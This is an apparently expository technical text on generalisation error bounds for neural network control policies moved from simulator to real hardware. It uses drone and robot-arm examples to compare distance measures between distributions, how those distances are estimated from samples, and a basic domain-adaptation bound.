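# Generalisation error bounds for neural network policies deployed on a different distribution from the one they were trained on

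## Policies, value functions and the two distributions

A generalisation error bound is a mathematical guarantee on how large a trained model's error can be on data outside its training sample. Textbook versions assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption usually fails for neural networks that control machines, because engineers train them in a simulator, or on recordings of a human operator, and then run them on hardware whose weight, sensors and surroundings are different. Bounds for this situation start with the error on the source distribution, which produced the training data, and add a term for how far that distribution is from the target distribution, which produces the data the network receives in use.

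In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a network that steers a quadcopter around obstacles to a goal point. In a simulator, they trained the part of the network that chooses the commands, using a model of a 0.752 kg drone. At a top speed of 3 m/s, 989 of 1,000 simulated test runs reached the goal, ten crashed and one ran out of time. The team then put the same network on a drone weighing over 7 kg and flew it between pillars in a field and a courtyard. All 24 outdoor flights at that top speed counted as successes. Could anyone have known this from the simulated runs alone?

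### The vocabulary of control

The *state* is everything about the drone and its surroundings that affects what happens next: position, velocity, tilt, motor speeds, obstacles and wind. An *action* is a command, here a forward speed, a climbing speed and a turning rate, which the network issues twelve times a second. The *transition* is the rule, usually partly random, that produces the next state from the current state and action. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, high for progress towards the goal and low for jerky turns. Many papers instead use a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

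A *policy*, written π, is a function from states to actions. A real drone has no direct access to its state, only to *observations*. In the work of Dutta and colleagues, these are a 192 by 108 pixel depth image, an estimate of where the goal is, and the drone's rates of rotation.

The *horizon* H is the number of steps in a run, or episode. The drone simulator ends an episode after 480 steps, which is 40 seconds. Other work lets the run go on indefinitely and uses a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as one now. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so a discount acts as a soft horizon of roughly that many steps. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) sets γ = 0.99 for a small network that flew ten different quadrotors. This gives a soft horizon of 100 steps, or one second of flight, and a reward that far ahead still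 counts about 0.37 times as much as one now.

The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected total discounted reward from state s when π chooses every action. Its companion Q^π(s, a) fixes the first action as a and leaves the rest to π. One step of bookkeeping connects them:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V^π(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Networks often learn V or Q as well as π, and a learned value function can go wrong on a new distribution just as a policy can. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard textbook treatment of both the discounted and the finite-horizon case.

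*Occupancy* is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits when it runs. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a survey, describes it as the policy's "footprint". In the discounted case,

ρ_π(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor (1−γ) makes the whole thing add up to 1, so ρ_π is an ordinary probability distribution. Multiply it by the reward, add over all states and actions, and the expected return of the policy comes out as

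J(π) = E[r(s, a)] / (1−γ), with (s, a) drawn from ρ_π.

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning (2020)* uses this identity to turn a difference between two occupancies into a difference in return. Dividing by 1−γ magnifies small losses when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.01 in average reward per step lowers the return by 1. If the reward function is the same in both environments, a policy's return can differ between them only if its occupancy differs.

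A *loss* turns an outcome into an error, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It can score a single prediction or a whole run, for instance 1 for a failed flight and 0 for a successful one. Its exact definition can be misleading. Dutta and colleagues counted a flight as a success when the drone's own positioning device measured it as within 1 m of the goal. All 18 flights that relied on camera-based positioning met this criterion, but by tape measure the drone was 2.27 m from the goal on average. A loss based on the tape measure would turn some of those successes into failures. A bound that relates source error to target error must use the same loss function for both.

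The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. Theorems can use this constant to bound how much a policy's output changes when its input changes by a given amount. Suppose a policy's commanded speed changes by at most 0.5 m/s for each metre of change in its position input. The camera-based positioning drifted by up to 3 m outdoors, which would change this hypothetical policy's command by at most 1.5 m/s.

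### What differs between training and use

For the drone, the differences fall under five headings.

| What differs | In the simulator | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | Random start and goal points among pillars, panels and walls | A few hand-built layouts of pillars |
| Dynamics | 0.752 kg, with mass and inertia varied by ±10% | Over 7 kg |
| Disturbances | Random noise of ±5% on the drone's movement | Crosswinds of up to 14 km/h |
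| Observations | ±2% noise on position, slightly blurred depth images | Position drift of up to 3 m, difficult light |
| States the policy leads to | Those its commands produce on the light model | Those its commands produce on the heavy drone |

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists many further causes of the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments. Battery voltage drops under load, which reduces the torque available for hard manoeuvres, and simulators rarely model this. Real sensor noise depends on motion, temperature and lighting, but many simulators add Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Motors also respond with a delay. The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference in return for a given policy, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The performance gap can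 be small even when the reality gap is large.

The aircraft's built-in controller probably compensates for much of the drone's tenfold increase in mass, because the network sets target speeds and the controller works out the rotor thrust needed to reach them. Short delays can do disproportionate damage. Eschmann and colleagues found that errors in the modelled physics hardly hampered transfer to real quadrotors, but some aircraft bobbed up and down, which the team could reproduce in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. A distance between environments that gives every physical parameter equal weight would wrongly rank the difference in mass above the delay.

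In machine learning, *covariate shift* means that the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same, as when the trees stand in new places. *Concept shift* means that the right response changes. For example, a drone that brakes more slowly should turn earlier in response to the same image. Concept shift is harder for any theory to handle, because a policy can learn the wrong action from source data, however much of it there is.

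The last row of the table has no counterpart in ordinary prediction problems. A policy's actions help to decide its next state, whereas an image classifier does not choose its next image, and small errors can compound over a run. The commanded speed also affects which states a policy reaches. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) flew a simulator-trained drone through forests and over snowy slopes without a crash at 3 and 5 m/s. At 7 m/s it completed eight flights out of ten, and at 10 m/s the success rate was 60%. They attribute part of the drop to aerodynamics, battery power drops and motion blur, which start to matter at that speed and widen the gap between simulator and world. The simulator was the same at every speed, but faster flight took the drone into states where it was less accurate.

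### Three parts of the deployment error

Write ε_T(π) for the expected loss of a policy on the target, ε_S(π) for its expected loss on the source, and ε̂_S(π) for its average loss on the n source episodes actually collected. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

ε_T(π) = ε̂_S(π) + [ε_S(π) − ε̂_S(π)] + [ε_T(π) − ε_S(π)].

The first term is the training error, which can be computed. The first bracket is the *sampling gap*, the part due to having a finite sample, and the second is the *shift gap*. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, call the two brackets intrinsic and external error, and say that reinforcement learning research tends to mix them up. Either bracket can be negative. For example, a policy may do better on an easy target than it did in training. Bounds replace each bracket with its largest plausible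 size.

Some papers measure the learned policy against the best available one rather than against zero error. *Promoting Generalization for Exact Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation (2023)* does this for policies inside optimisation software. Both gaps then appear twice, once for each policy, and the training term drops out because the learned policy is chosen to have the lowest training loss.

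More source data shrinks only the sampling gap. For a given policy π, ε̂_S(π) approaches ε_S(π) as n grows, but the difference between ε_S(π) and ε_T(π) does not depend on n. Retraining on the larger sample yields a different policy, whose shift gap may be smaller or larger and need not approach zero as n grows. Changing the source distribution S can help. Dutta and colleagues did this by varying the simulated drone's mass and adding noise to its sensors, a practice known as domain randomisation.

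### Reading "with probability at least 1−δ"

Nearly every bound in this field holds "with probability at least 1−δ". Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest example. Fix a policy in advance, run it for n independent source episodes, and record for each a cost between 0 and 1. Then for any t > 0,

Pr( |ε̂_S(π) − ε_S(π)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1−δ,

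|ε̂_S(π) − ε_S(π)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69. Dividing this by 2,000 gives 0.00184, whose square root is 0.043.

The probability refers to the draw of the 1,000 episodes. If many teams each ran the same policy for 1,000 fresh episodes, in the long run at least 95% of them would get an average within 0.043 of the true expected cost. It does not mean that 95% of flights succeed. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the margin only from 0.043 to 0.062, but halving the margin at the same δ takes four times as many episodes.

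If each simulated drone run is treated as an independent draw, 11 failures in 1,000 runs give an average cost of 0.011 and a source failure rate of at most 0.054 at 95% confidence. If the shift gap between the simulator and the courtyard were 0.20, a value chosen only for illustration, the target failure rate could be as high as 0.254. A hundred times as many simulated runs with the same average would cut the sampling margin to 0.0043 and the total to about 0.215, but no number of further runs would bring the total below 0.211. Using the 24 outdoor flights directly gives a margin of 0.28, which is optimistic because the flights were repeated trials on a few layouts rather than independent draws.

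Hoeffding's inequality also requires the policy to be fixed before the episodes are collected. Training breaks this condition because it picks a policy that did well on those same episodes, partly by luck, so the policy's results on them overstate how good it is. Wang and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, each policy update also changes the distribution of later episodes. A bound for a trained network therefore has to hold for every policy that training could have picked, which is why it depends on the network's size and smoothness.

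### Prediction error and the cost of running the policy

The errors above were costs of whole runs. Many policies, however, come from *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, and there the training loss measures something narrower. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, write the two quantities side by side. The first is the prediction error on the expert's own states,

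E[ Σ_t ‖π(s_t^E) − a_t^E‖² ], for t = 1 to H,

where s_t^E and a_t^E are the states and actions of the expert. The second is the trajectory error,

E[ Σ_t min{1, ‖s_t − s_t^E‖² + ‖a_t − a_t^E‖²} ],

where s_t and a_t come from letting the learned policy run by itself from the same start. A small trajectory error does guarantee a total cost close to the expert's, provided the cost is Lipschitz. A small prediction error guarantees no such thing. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some quite well-behaved systems the error in execution exceeds the prediction error by a factor exponential in H, whenever the imitator is smooth and deterministic.

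A policy with low error on held-out demonstrations can also fail on real hardware. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared several imitation policies over 930 runs in which a cheap robot arm had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. The arm never left its rest pose in 96% of that policy's runs.

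Suppose the demonstrator waits for 30 frames before moving. A policy that commands "stay" whenever the arm is at rest agrees with the demonstrator on 29 of those frames and errs on one. When the policy controls the arm, the arm never moves, because each "stay" command leads to the same image and so to the same command. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator eventually moves in all of them. When Cowling removed the idle frames at the start of the training demonstrations, success went from 2 runs in 40 to 34 in 70.

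Cowling acknowledges that the policies' prediction errors are not all comparable, because the policies predict different numbers of steps ahead and errors grow with distance into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5, however, both predict 50 steps ahead. With 200 training demonstrations, their prediction errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of this difference came from how often the arm started to move. Among runs in which it did start, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

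Here the source S is the expert's occupancy and the target T is the learned policy's, so a shift arises even if the robot, the room and the ball stay the same.

The bounds for such policies draw on three lines of work. Domain adaptation compares error under two fixed distributions, mostly for single predictions. Reinforcement learning theory deals with return over many steps. It also deals with how well logged data cover the states a new policy would visit, as Jiang and Xie (2025) set out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. Control theory adds the concept of stability, which determines whether a small deviation dies away or grows.

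## Measuring the discrepancy between two distributions

Any bound on the shift gap requires a measure of how far the target distribution lies from the source. Statisticians have many such measures, which can give very different values for the same shift. If a drone's take-off point moves by 10 cm, the distance can be 0.04, 0.1, 1 or infinity, depending on the formula. A useful distance must be large enough to cover the change in a policy's expected loss, small enough to keep the bound informative, and possible to estimate from data.

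Two examples illustrate the differences. In the *strip* example, a simulator starts the drone at a random position along a one-metre strip, so its position x is uniform on [0, 1]. The real strip lies 10 cm further on, so x is uniform on [0.1, 1.1]. In the *pad* example, the simulated drone always starts at 0 and the real one always starts at 0.1.

### Total variation, density ratio and KL divergence

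*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

TV(S, T) = sup_A |S(A) − T(A)|,

where A ranges over all events and "sup" is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. It runs from 0 to 1. In the strip example, the event "x is below 0.1" has probability 0.1 under the source and 0 under the target. No event shows a larger difference, so the total variation is 0.1. In the pad example, "x is exactly 0" has probability 1 under the source and 0 under the target, which makes the total variation 1. It would still be 1 if the pad had moved by a millimetre or a kilometre, because the formula takes no account of how far apart two positions are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, work with twice this quantity, the L1 divergence, as many others do. A factor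 of 2 between two published bounds is therefore often only a matter of convention.

The *density ratio* w(x) = t(x)/s(x) divides the target density by the source density. It turns averages over the source into averages over the target:

E_T[ℓ(x)] = E_S[w(x) · ℓ(x)]

for any loss ℓ, provided the source covers every state that the target can produce. If w never exceeds 3, the expected loss on the target is at most three times the expected loss on the source. In the strip example w equals 1 between 0.1 and 1, but it is infinite between 1 and 1.1, where the simulator never starts a run. Ten uncovered centimetres are enough to make the guarantee empty. Bounds for policies trained on logged data use the largest density ratio under the name of concentrability.

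The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average logarithm of the same ratio over the target:

KL(T‖S) = E_T[ ln w(x) ].

The maximum density ratio of target to source and the KL divergence KL(T‖S) both depend on which distribution is the target T and which is the source S. If the target is uniform on [0, 0.5] and the source is uniform on [0, 1], the ratio is at most 2 and KL(T‖S) is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the two distributions are swapped, both measures are infinite. A source broader than the target therefore does better on both measures than a narrower one, and engineers aim for such a source when they randomise a simulator.

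Noise can make the KL divergence finite. If both starting positions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m and means 10 cm apart, the divergence is only 0.005. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, it is 50. The density ratio is unbounded in both cases because it keeps growing in the tail. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds total variation using the KL divergence. For the wider Gaussians, it gives an upper bound of 0.05, and the true total variation is 0.04.

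### Choosing the test functions

The shift gap is a difference between two expectations of a single function, the loss that the policy incurs in each state. Total variation guards against differences in every conceivable event, including events on which no policy's loss depends. A narrower distance can restrict attention to functions that matter. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study the general form, the *integral probability metric*:

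γ_G(S, T) = sup_{g ∈ G} |E_S[g(x)] − E_T[g(x)]|.

The set G holds the test functions. If the policy's loss belongs to G, the shift gap cannot exceed γ_G. Enlarging G covers more losses, but the distance grows and takes more data to estimate. If G contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, γ_G is the total variation distance. No choice of G makes γ_G equal to the KL divergence, which is a φ-divergence, meaning that it averages a convex function of the density ratio. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial φ-divergence that also has the form γ_G.

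The *d_A distance* keeps the formula of total variation but limits the events to a chosen collection 𝒜:

d_A(S, T) = sup_{a ∈ 𝒜} |S(a) − T(a)|.

The test functions for d_A equal 1 inside a set and 0 outside. For a class F of classifiers, Ben-David and colleagues use the sets on which two members of F disagree. If F consists of policies that brake on one side of some threshold, such as "brake if x is above 0.7", two policies disagree on an interval or on everything outside one. With these sets, d_A is 0.1 in the strip example and 1 in the pad example, the same as total variation.

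Total variation and d_A differ greatly when the real sensor rounds its readings. Suppose the strip stays where it was, but the sensor reports only the midpoint of the millimetre the drone is in. The event "x is one of the thousand midpoints" then has probability 0 in the simulator and 1 in reality, so the total variation is 1. The probability of any interval changes by at most 0.001, and so does d_A. This small change matches the behaviour of a threshold policy, which brakes almost exactly as often as before.

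Braking is a yes-or-no decision, but most controllers output real numbers. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to other losses with the *discrepancy distance*:

disc_L(S, T) = max_{f, f′ ∈ F} | E_S[L(f(x), f′(x))] − E_T[L(f(x), f′(x))] |.

The average disagreement between two functions in the class can differ between the source and the target. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all pairs of functions. For classifiers with a loss of 1 per mistake, it equals d_A taken over the regions where two functions in the class disagree.

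For linear functions the maximum has a closed form. Let f(x) = wx and f′(x) = w′x, with both slopes in [−1, 1], and use squared loss. The disagreement at x is (w − w′)²x². The slopes differ most when one is 1 and the other −1, which makes (w − w′)² equal to 4. Hence

disc(S, T) = 4 · | E_S[x²] − E_T[x²] |.

In the strip example, E_S[x²] is 1/3. The target has mean 0.6 and variance 1/12, so E_T[x²] = 0.36 + 0.0833 = 0.4433. The difference is 0.11, and the discrepancy is four times this, or 0.44. In the pad example, the second moments are 0 and 0.01, so the discrepancy is 0.04. When the input is a vector and the weight vectors have length at most 1, the same argument gives a discrepancy of four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two second-moment matrices.

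Total variation is ten times larger for the pad example than for the strip example, but this discrepancy is eleven times smaller. All linear functions through the origin have similar values near 0, so a displacement there adds little to the discrepancy, but their values can differ widely at the far end of the strip. The strip's discrepancy of 0.44 exceeds its total variation of 0.1 because squared loss on the strip can reach 4.84 rather than 1. Values of different distance measures are comparable only after accounting for the scale of the loss.

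### Wasserstein distance and its dual

The *Wasserstein distance* of order 1 treats probability as a pile of material and asks for the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other:

W₁(S, T) = inf E‖x − y‖,

where "inf" means the smallest value over all plans. A plan is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x follows the source and y the target. In the strip example, one plan moves every point 10 cm to the right and costs 0.1. Another leaves the overlap alone and carries the first 10 cm of the strip to the far end, so a tenth of the mass travels one metre. This also costs 0.1. In the pad example the only plan costs 0.1, and for the rounding sensor the average displacement is a quarter of a millimetre, or 0.00025.

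How can anyone be sure that no cheaper plan exists for the strip? *Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality* gives the answer, and it also shows that W₁ is an integral probability metric:

W₁(S, T) = sup |E_S[g(x)] − E_T[g(x)]|, over all g with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

Half of this is easy to prove. For any plan and any such g,

|E_S[g(x)] − E_T[g(y)]| = |E[g(x) − g(y)]| ≤ E|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ E‖x − y‖.

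Every test function therefore gives a lower bound on W₁, and every plan gives an upper bound. The hard part of the theorem is proving that the largest lower bound equals the smallest upper bound. For the strip, the test function g(x) = x has expectation 0.5 under the source and 0.6 under the target. The difference of 0.1 is a lower bound that equals the upper bound from the plans above, so W₁ is exactly 0.1.

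If a policy's loss changes by at most L per metre, the loss divided by L is a valid test function, so the shift gap is at most L · W₁. With L = 0.5, either example gives a gap of at most 0.05. Weed and Bach (2017) point out in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the Wasserstein distance is generally finite even when the KL divergence is not, which makes it convenient for comparing samples.

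W₁ requires the user to supply a distance between states. Changing the units from metres to centimetres raises W₁ from 0.1 to 10 but leaves total variation and the density ratio unchanged. A real state mixes metres, radians and metres per second, so the choice of units affects how much each quantity contributes to W₁. The loss must also be Lipschitz continuous with a finite constant L. A loss of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise can jump when the drone's path moves a millimetre towards a pillar. Such a loss has no finite L, so a small W₁ does not guarantee a small change in expected loss.

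### Kernels and networks as test functions

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) draws its test functions from a set built on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2τ²), where τ is its width. The test functions are weighted sums of such bumps, with a limit of 1 on a norm that penalises rough functions. The best test function has an explicit formula, which leaves only averages to compute:

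MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)],

with x and x′ independent draws from the source, and y and y′ from the target. In the pad example with a width of 1 m, this is 2 − 2·exp(−0.005), or about 0.01, so the MMD is 0.1. At a width of 10 cm it is 0.89. A wide kernel gives values close to those of the Wasserstein distance, and a narrow one registers almost any separation as large.

The Gaussian kernel's set contains only infinitely smooth functions. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise. These units put kinks in the policy and usually in its loss. A loss with kinks is outside the set, so a small MMD does not by itself bound the network's shift gap.

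The *neural network distance* avoids this mismatch by using networks as test functions:

d_NN(S, T) = sup_{D ∈ 𝒟} |E_S[D(x)] − E_T[D(x)]|,

where 𝒟 contains all networks of a given architecture, with limits on their weights or outputs. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, introduced it to analyse systems in which one network produces artificial images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, apply it to control. Their D takes a state and an action, and the distance compares the occupancy of an expert with that of its imitator.

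The value depends on the limits placed on the networks. If their Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the value cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance, and a single linear unit is enough to reach 0.1 in both examples. If the outputs must stay between 0 and 1 but the weights are free, one steep sigmoid unit (a smooth step from 0 to 1) can bring the value as close as desired to total variation.

| Distance | Strip: [0, 1] to [0.1, 1.1] | Pad: 0 to 0.1 |
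|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Largest density ratio | infinite | infinite |
| KL divergence | infinite | infinite |
| d_A, intervals and their complements | 0.1 | 1 |
| Discrepancy, slopes in [−1, 1], squared loss | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, width 1 m | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, width 10 cm | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Neural network distance, Lipschitz constant at most 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
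| Neural network distance, outputs in [0, 1], free weights | 0.1 | 1 |

### Different distributions with zero discrepancy

Mansour and colleagues note that the discrepancy can be zero between two different distributions, so it is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense. Suppose x is now the drone's sideways offset from a line it should follow. The simulator produces only offsets to the right, uniform on [0, 1], and in use the drone meets only offsets to the left, uniform on [−1, 0]. The two distributions don't overlap, so total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. W₁ is also 1. But E[x²] is 1/3 under both distributions, so the discrepancy for linear functions under squared loss is 0.

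This is desirable if the correct steering command is linear in the offset, say w*x. A learned policy wx then has expected squared error (w − w*)²/3 on either side, so the shift gap is zero. No policy in the class can fit the right-hand data well and the left-hand data badly, so the missing overlap does no harm. Any distance based on density ratios would have ruled out the transfer.

If the correct command were |x| instead, the policy f(x) = x would have no error on the right, but its error on the left would be E[(x − |x|)²] = E[4x²] = 4/3. The policy would steer the wrong way on every run on the left, even though the source error and the discrepancy are both zero. This is because the discrepancy compares members of the class only with one another, not with the correct command. Adaptation bounds therefore include a separate term, the joint error, for cases where no single function in the class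 suits both distributions.

The distance can instead include the correct output. *Generalization Bounds for Representative Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses an integral probability metric whose test functions are the losses L(f(x), y), where y is the correct output. In the |x| example, the expected loss of slope w is (w − 1)²/3 on the right and (w + 1)²/3 on the left. The difference reaches 4/3 at w = 1, so this distance does detect the failure. However, estimating it requires correct outputs from the target distribution, which the engineer usually lacks.

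### Estimating a distance from unlabelled samples

In practice, we have only m states sampled from the source distribution S and n from the target distribution T. The empirical distributions Ŝ and T̂ put equal weight on each state in their respective samples. We need to know how close the distance between Ŝ and T̂ is to the distance between S and T.

Two samples from the same continuous distribution almost surely share no point, so the total variation between the samples is 1, its maximum, even though the true value is 0. A better estimator does not fix this in general. Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite a proof that for any way of estimating probabilities from samples, there is a distribution on which the error for some event stays above 1/4, however large the sample. They also report that estimates of the KL divergence can converge arbitrarily slowly. The MMD is easy to estimate, and total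 variation is at least half the MMD when the kernel never exceeds 1. In the strip example, the narrow kernel gives a lower bound of 0.068 on total variation. This is only a partial remedy, because a guarantee needs an upper bound.

The discrepancy distance behaves much better. Corollary 7 of Mansour and colleagues covers losses of the form |f(x) − f′(x)|^q that never exceed M. With probability at least 1−δ,

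disc(S, T) ≤ disc(Ŝ, T̂) + 4q·[R̂_S(F) + R̂_T(F)] + 3M·[ √(ln(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) ].

The middle term contains the *Rademacher complexity* of the class on each sample. This is the highest correlation that any function in F achieves with random signs attached to the sampled states, averaged over the signs, so it is high for a class that can fit noise. The last term is a Hoeffding margin like the one used above for the source error. The proof uses the triangle inequality to go from S to Ŝ, from Ŝ to T̂ and from T̂ to T. No step needs a label or a reward, so the only target data required are recorded states.

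Suppose that x lies in [−1, 1], the slopes lie in [−½, ½] and the loss is squared, so that q = 2 and M = 1. Take 10,000 states from each distribution and δ = 0.05. Each complexity is at most 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the middle term is at most 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. The last term is 3 × 0.030 = 0.09. The true discrepancy could therefore exceed the measured one by up to 0.25, when its maximum possible value is 1. For this class, the discrepancy is the difference between the two averages of x², so Hoeffding's inequality can be applied directly to those averages, which gives a margin of 0.03. The general theorem's margin is about eight times larger, even though the class has only one parameter.

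For d_A there is also a practical recipe. Ben-David and colleagues label every source state 0 and every target state 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the collection of sets contains the complement of each of its members, the distance between the samples is

d_A(Ŝ, T̂) = 1 − (share of source states misclassified + share of target states misclassified),

for the best classifier that the collection allows. In the strip example a threshold at 0.55 misclassifies 45% of each, and 1 − 0.9 gives back the 0.1 found earlier.

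Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most useful classes. *Transferability in Deep Learning*, a survey from 2022, describes the usual substitute of training a discriminator network and using its error. An imperfect discriminator misclassifies more states than the best classifier would, so the result understates the distance, and a bound that relies on it may be false. The result also depends on the type of classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows intermingled source and target samples that a linear classifier fails to separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well.

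Richer classifiers need more data because the margin in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues grows with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the sets in 𝒜 can split in every possible way. The VC dimension is 3 for intervals and their complements, and 10,000 states from each distribution then give a margin of 0.12. At a VC dimension of 10,000, the same number of states gives a margin of 6.3, which is uninformative because d_A can never exceed 1.

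Arora and colleagues found a similar dependence for the neural network distance. Estimating it to within ε requires a number of samples proportional to p/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of parameters. By the same calculation, the distance can miss some differences between distributions. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is a million. A target distribution that only repeats some fixed list of a few million states could therefore be within 0.1 of a continuous source distribution, and more samples would not reveal the difference. This is harmless if the policy's loss is itself a network in the class, because the average loss then differs by at most 0.1 between the two distributions. Xu and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off in imitation learning, where a simpler class of discriminators lowers the estimation error, but only a richer one can guarantee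 that the imitator's return is close to the expert's.

The Wasserstein distance has a different weakness, which is that it gets harder to estimate from samples as the dimension d of the state grows. For d above 2, the distance between a continuous distribution and n samples from it shrinks only as n^(−1/d), a result that Weed and Bach trace to Dudley in 1968. This is because any transport plan must move each bit of probability at least as far as the nearest sample, and covering a d-dimensional cube to within a distance r takes on the order of (1/r)^d points. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many samples in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. With 10,000 samples, n^(−1/d) is 0.05 in three dimensions, 0.40 in ten, and 0.9996 for the drone's depth images, which have 20,736 pixels each.

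Arora and colleagues give an extreme case, a high-dimensional Gaussian whose points lie at a distance of about 1 from the origin. Unless the number of samples is exponential in the dimension, the Wasserstein distance between the Gaussian and a sample drawn from it is at least 1.1. Two independent samples from it would look far apart, and a bound based on the measured distance would include a large shift even though there is none.

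The rate is often better for real data. Weed and Bach proved that it depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than on the number of coordinates. In a courtyard that never changes, a noise-free depth image depends only on the drone's position and orientation, which are six numbers, so the rate would be n^(−1/6), or 0.22 for 10,000 images. Varied layouts and sensor noise raise the dimension.

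MMD estimates converge at the rate 1/√m + 1/√n in any dimension, but the MMD itself can shrink as the dimension grows. Sriperumbudur and colleagues work out the MMD between two Gaussians with variance 2 whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate, using a kernel of width 1. Their formula gives 0.29 in one dimension, 0.12 in five and 0.0004 in twenty, even though the distance between the means increases with dimension. With 250 samples the sampling error is on the order of 0.06, which is far larger than the MMD in twenty dimensions. A wider kernel slows the decline but is less sensitive to fine differences.

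Most of these results assume independent draws. Successive states in one flight are strongly correlated, so 480 states from one flight carry far less information than 480 states from separate flights. Keeping only one state per flight is the safe choice. However, *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) extends its bounds to Markov chains, in which each state depends on the one before.

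| Distance | What it needs | What it leaves out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | A bounded loss | How far probability has moved | Equals 1 without overlap; samples cannot estimate it in general |
| KL divergence | A source that covers the target | How far probability has moved | Infinite if the target leaves the source's range |
| Density ratio | A source that covers the target | How far probability has moved | One rarely covered region can make it huge |
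| d_A | A collection of sets with finite VC dimension | Differences that no set in the collection registers | Large collections, where the sampling margin exceeds 1 |
| Discrepancy | A function class, a loss and unlabelled states | Shifts that change no average disagreement within the class, and any change in the correct response | A correct response outside the class; networks, for which the maximum is hard to find |
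| Wasserstein-1 | A distance between states and a Lipschitz loss | Little: very small displacements count for almost nothing | Losses that jump, such as crashes; estimation in high dimension |
| MMD | A kernel and its width | Differences much finer than the kernel, in practice | Losses outside the kernel's set; values that fade in high dimension |
| Neural network distance | A network class with limits on weights or outputs | Differences that no network of that size detects | Large networks, which need many samples; imperfect training, which understates it |

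## From training error to deployment error: the basic bound

The basic bound connects a discrepancy, which compares the functions of a class with one another, to the deployment error, which compares one function with the correct action. In the simplest setting, a policy makes one yes-or-no decision in each state, such as whether to brake, and its decisions do not affect the source or target distribution of states. Let y_S(x) and y_T(x) be the correct decisions in state x on the source and the target, respectively. Let ε_S(f, g) be the probability that functions f and g disagree on a state drawn from the source. The source error of f is ε_S(f) = ε_S(f, y_S), and ε_T is defined the same way on the target.

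### Source error, discrepancy and joint error

Ben-David and colleagues get from one distribution to the other through a function that does well on both. Let f* be the member of F with the lowest sum ε_S(f*) + ε_T(f*). This lowest sum is the *joint error* λ. For any f in F,

ε_T(f) ≤ ε_T(f, f*) + ε_T(f*)

≤ ε_S(f, f*) + disc(S, T) + ε_T(f*)

≤ ε_S(f) + ε_S(f*) + disc(S, T) + ε_T(f*)

= ε_S(f) + disc(S, T) + λ.

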